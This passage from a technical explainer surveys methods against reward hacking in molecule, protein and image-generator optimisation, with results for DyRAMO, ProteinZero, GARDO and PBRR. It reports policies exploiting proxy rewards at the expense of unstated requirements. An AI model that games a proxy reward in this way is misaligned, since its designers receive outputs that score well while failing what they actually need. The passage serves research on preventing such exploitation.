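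Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025) used a rule closer to a support constraint in *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*. They designed cancer drugs that block the protein EGFR, using three predictors, for activity, stability in the body and ability to cross membranes. A molecule received a reward only if, for every predictor, its similarity to at least one training molecule reached that predictor's threshold. Similarity beyond the thresholds added no reward. The method, DyRAMO, also searched for the best thresholds and set them at 0.66, 0.55 and 0.43, on a scale where 1 means that two molecules have the same structural features.

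With these limits, the examples shown contained a ring structure typical of known EGFR drugs. Without them, the program found molecules with high predicted values that looked nothing like known drugs. The limits still allowed discovery. The program produced gefitinib, an approved drug, even after the team removed approved drugs from the predictors' training data. The program that generates the molecules had its own training set of about 224,000 molecules. Nobody made or tested the new molecules, so the evidence that the search without limits failed is that its designs were far from the data.

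Similarity is an imperfect guide to behaviour. Yoshizawa and colleagues warn of *activity cliffs*, where two molecules have nearly the same structure but very different effects. Both would pass a similarity threshold. The rule also gets harder to satisfy as the number of predictors grows, and with 13 properties most of the thresholds had to be low.

ProteinZero uses an ordinary KL penalty when training models to find amino acid sequences that fold into a given shape. The reward combines predicted fold and predicted stability. Wang and colleagues found that models trained with this reward and the penalty still settled on a narrow set of high-scoring sequences. The reward didn't require variety, so they added a separate term to preserve it. The full method cut design failures by 36% to 48% compared with earlier methods, but that comparison doesn't show how much the KL penalty contributed. The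 team evaluated the designs only with computer models, including several that weren't used in training.

### Penalising only the doubtful outputs

A penalty on every output also holds back outputs whose scores are accurate. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the KL penalty to only about 10% of outputs when training image generators. Each proxy reward measures one thing, such as whether an image shows the right number of objects or contains legible text. The unstated requirement is that the image should also look good.

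GARDO ranks each batch of images by the proxy reward and by two other reward models, then penalises the images that rank much higher on the proxy than on the other two. It also resets the reference to the current policy from time to time, and gives extra reward to good images that differ from the rest of their group. The next table shows results for prompts about objects and their arrangement. HPSv3 is a model of human preferences that GARDO doesn't use in training.

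| Training | Proxy score | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No KL penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the diversity credit | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO, which penalises only some images, matched the proxy score of unpenalised training and avoided most of the loss in image quality, the unstated requirement. Penalising every image preserved quality better, and even improved on the original model, but gave a lower proxy score. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of penalising selectively, because GARDO also used a stronger penalty and a moving reference.

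One of the two extra reward models rates how attractive an image is, and the other predicts human preferences. GARDO's selection therefore relies on a rough measure of the requirement the proxy omits. A designer without such a measure would have to select outputs some other way, for example by distance from the data.

### The same limits apply to good new designs

The bounds on violations apply to any rare kind of design, including the kind an engineer hopes to discover. If one reference design in a million has a valuable new structure, a density ratio cap of 148 lets the policy produce that structure at most 0.015% of the time. A KL budget of 5 nats allows up to 41%. If no reference design has the structure, a support constraint excludes it completely. None of these rules can distinguish a rare mistake from a rare improvement, so tightening a rule to prevent mistakes restricts improvements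 equally.

For GARDO's counting test, the team trained models on prompts that asked for one to nine objects, then asked for ten. The original model succeeded 1% of the time. With a KL penalty on every image, success reached 9% at β = 0.04 and 27% at β = 0.01, compared with 28% for no penalty and 38% for GARDO. The stronger penalty held the model back even though ten objects were within the original model's support and raising success from 1% to 38% can take as little as 1.1 nats of KL.

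Likelihood can also be a poor guide when the engineer's goal differs from the process that shaped the data. *Efficient, Few-shot Directed Evolution with Energy Rank Alignment* concludes that a protein language model, which favours sequences evolution is likely to produce, doesn't provide a strong prior for arbitrary design tasks. For example, an industrial enzyme might need to work in a solvent that no organism contains. Natural sequences would then be little help in predicting which changes are safe.

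Takizawa and colleagues accept the loss of novelty because each laboratory test is expensive and they want designs that are likely to work. Where novelty matters more, new measurements can extend the region that a designer trusts, as Yoshizawa and colleagues suggest. They also suggest physical simulations that don't depend on similarity to past molecules. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* recommends adding basic chemical constraints to the reward, such as filters for undesirable structures. Once someone has noticed a requirement, an explicit constraint protects it without restricting designs that are unusual in other ways.

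### When the reference is poor

A poor reference may break the requirements itself, or it may meet them all but achieve little, like a cautious driver who is always late. An optimiser that stays close to the cautious driver will also meet the requirements, but it can't improve on the driver's results.

*From Supervision to Exploration* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning with protein language models, found that results depended on the starting model, the accuracy of the reward and the difficulty of the task. Training made sampling high-reward proteins more efficient but reduced their diversity.

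*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) tested divergence penalties with reference policies too weak for any of them to work. It used the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato-watering simulators in which Laidlaw and colleagues had tested such penalties. Two of the reference policies imitated only a few expert demonstrations, and the tomato-watering one had learned to water only some of the plants.

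Their method, PBRR, uses the reference for comparison but doesn't keep the policy close to it. It trains a policy on the proxy reward and collects preferences between that policy's runs and the reference's. It uses these preferences to learn a correction to add to the proxy reward, then repeats the process. Training keeps the correction small for pairs the proxy already ranks correctly. For pairs it ranks incorrectly, training mainly lowers the reward of the worse run, on the assumption that most reward hacking comes from rewards that are too high.

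PBRR's policies outperformed the reference in all four simulators and matched or beat every alternative, including methods that learned a reward from scratch and methods that combined learned corrections with a divergence penalty. PBRR still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference was a randomly initialised policy, so a bad run can evidently be useful for comparison even when it would be a terrible example to imitate.

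The labels in these experiments came from the true reward, with some simulated noise, so the simulated person comparing the runs took every requirement into account. A real person might miss a violation that is hard to see. Performance in the glucose simulator also eventually fell as training continued, even with the repaired reward.

Comparisons also work best on violations that happen often. If a policy breaks a requirement 41% of the time, ten sampled designs will include at least one violation 99.5% of the time. If the rate is 0.015%, a thousand sampled designs will include none 86% of the time. Testing optimised designs can therefore catch the frequent failures that a KL limit allows, but for very rare ones the designer still depends on a good reference and a limit on the density ratio.
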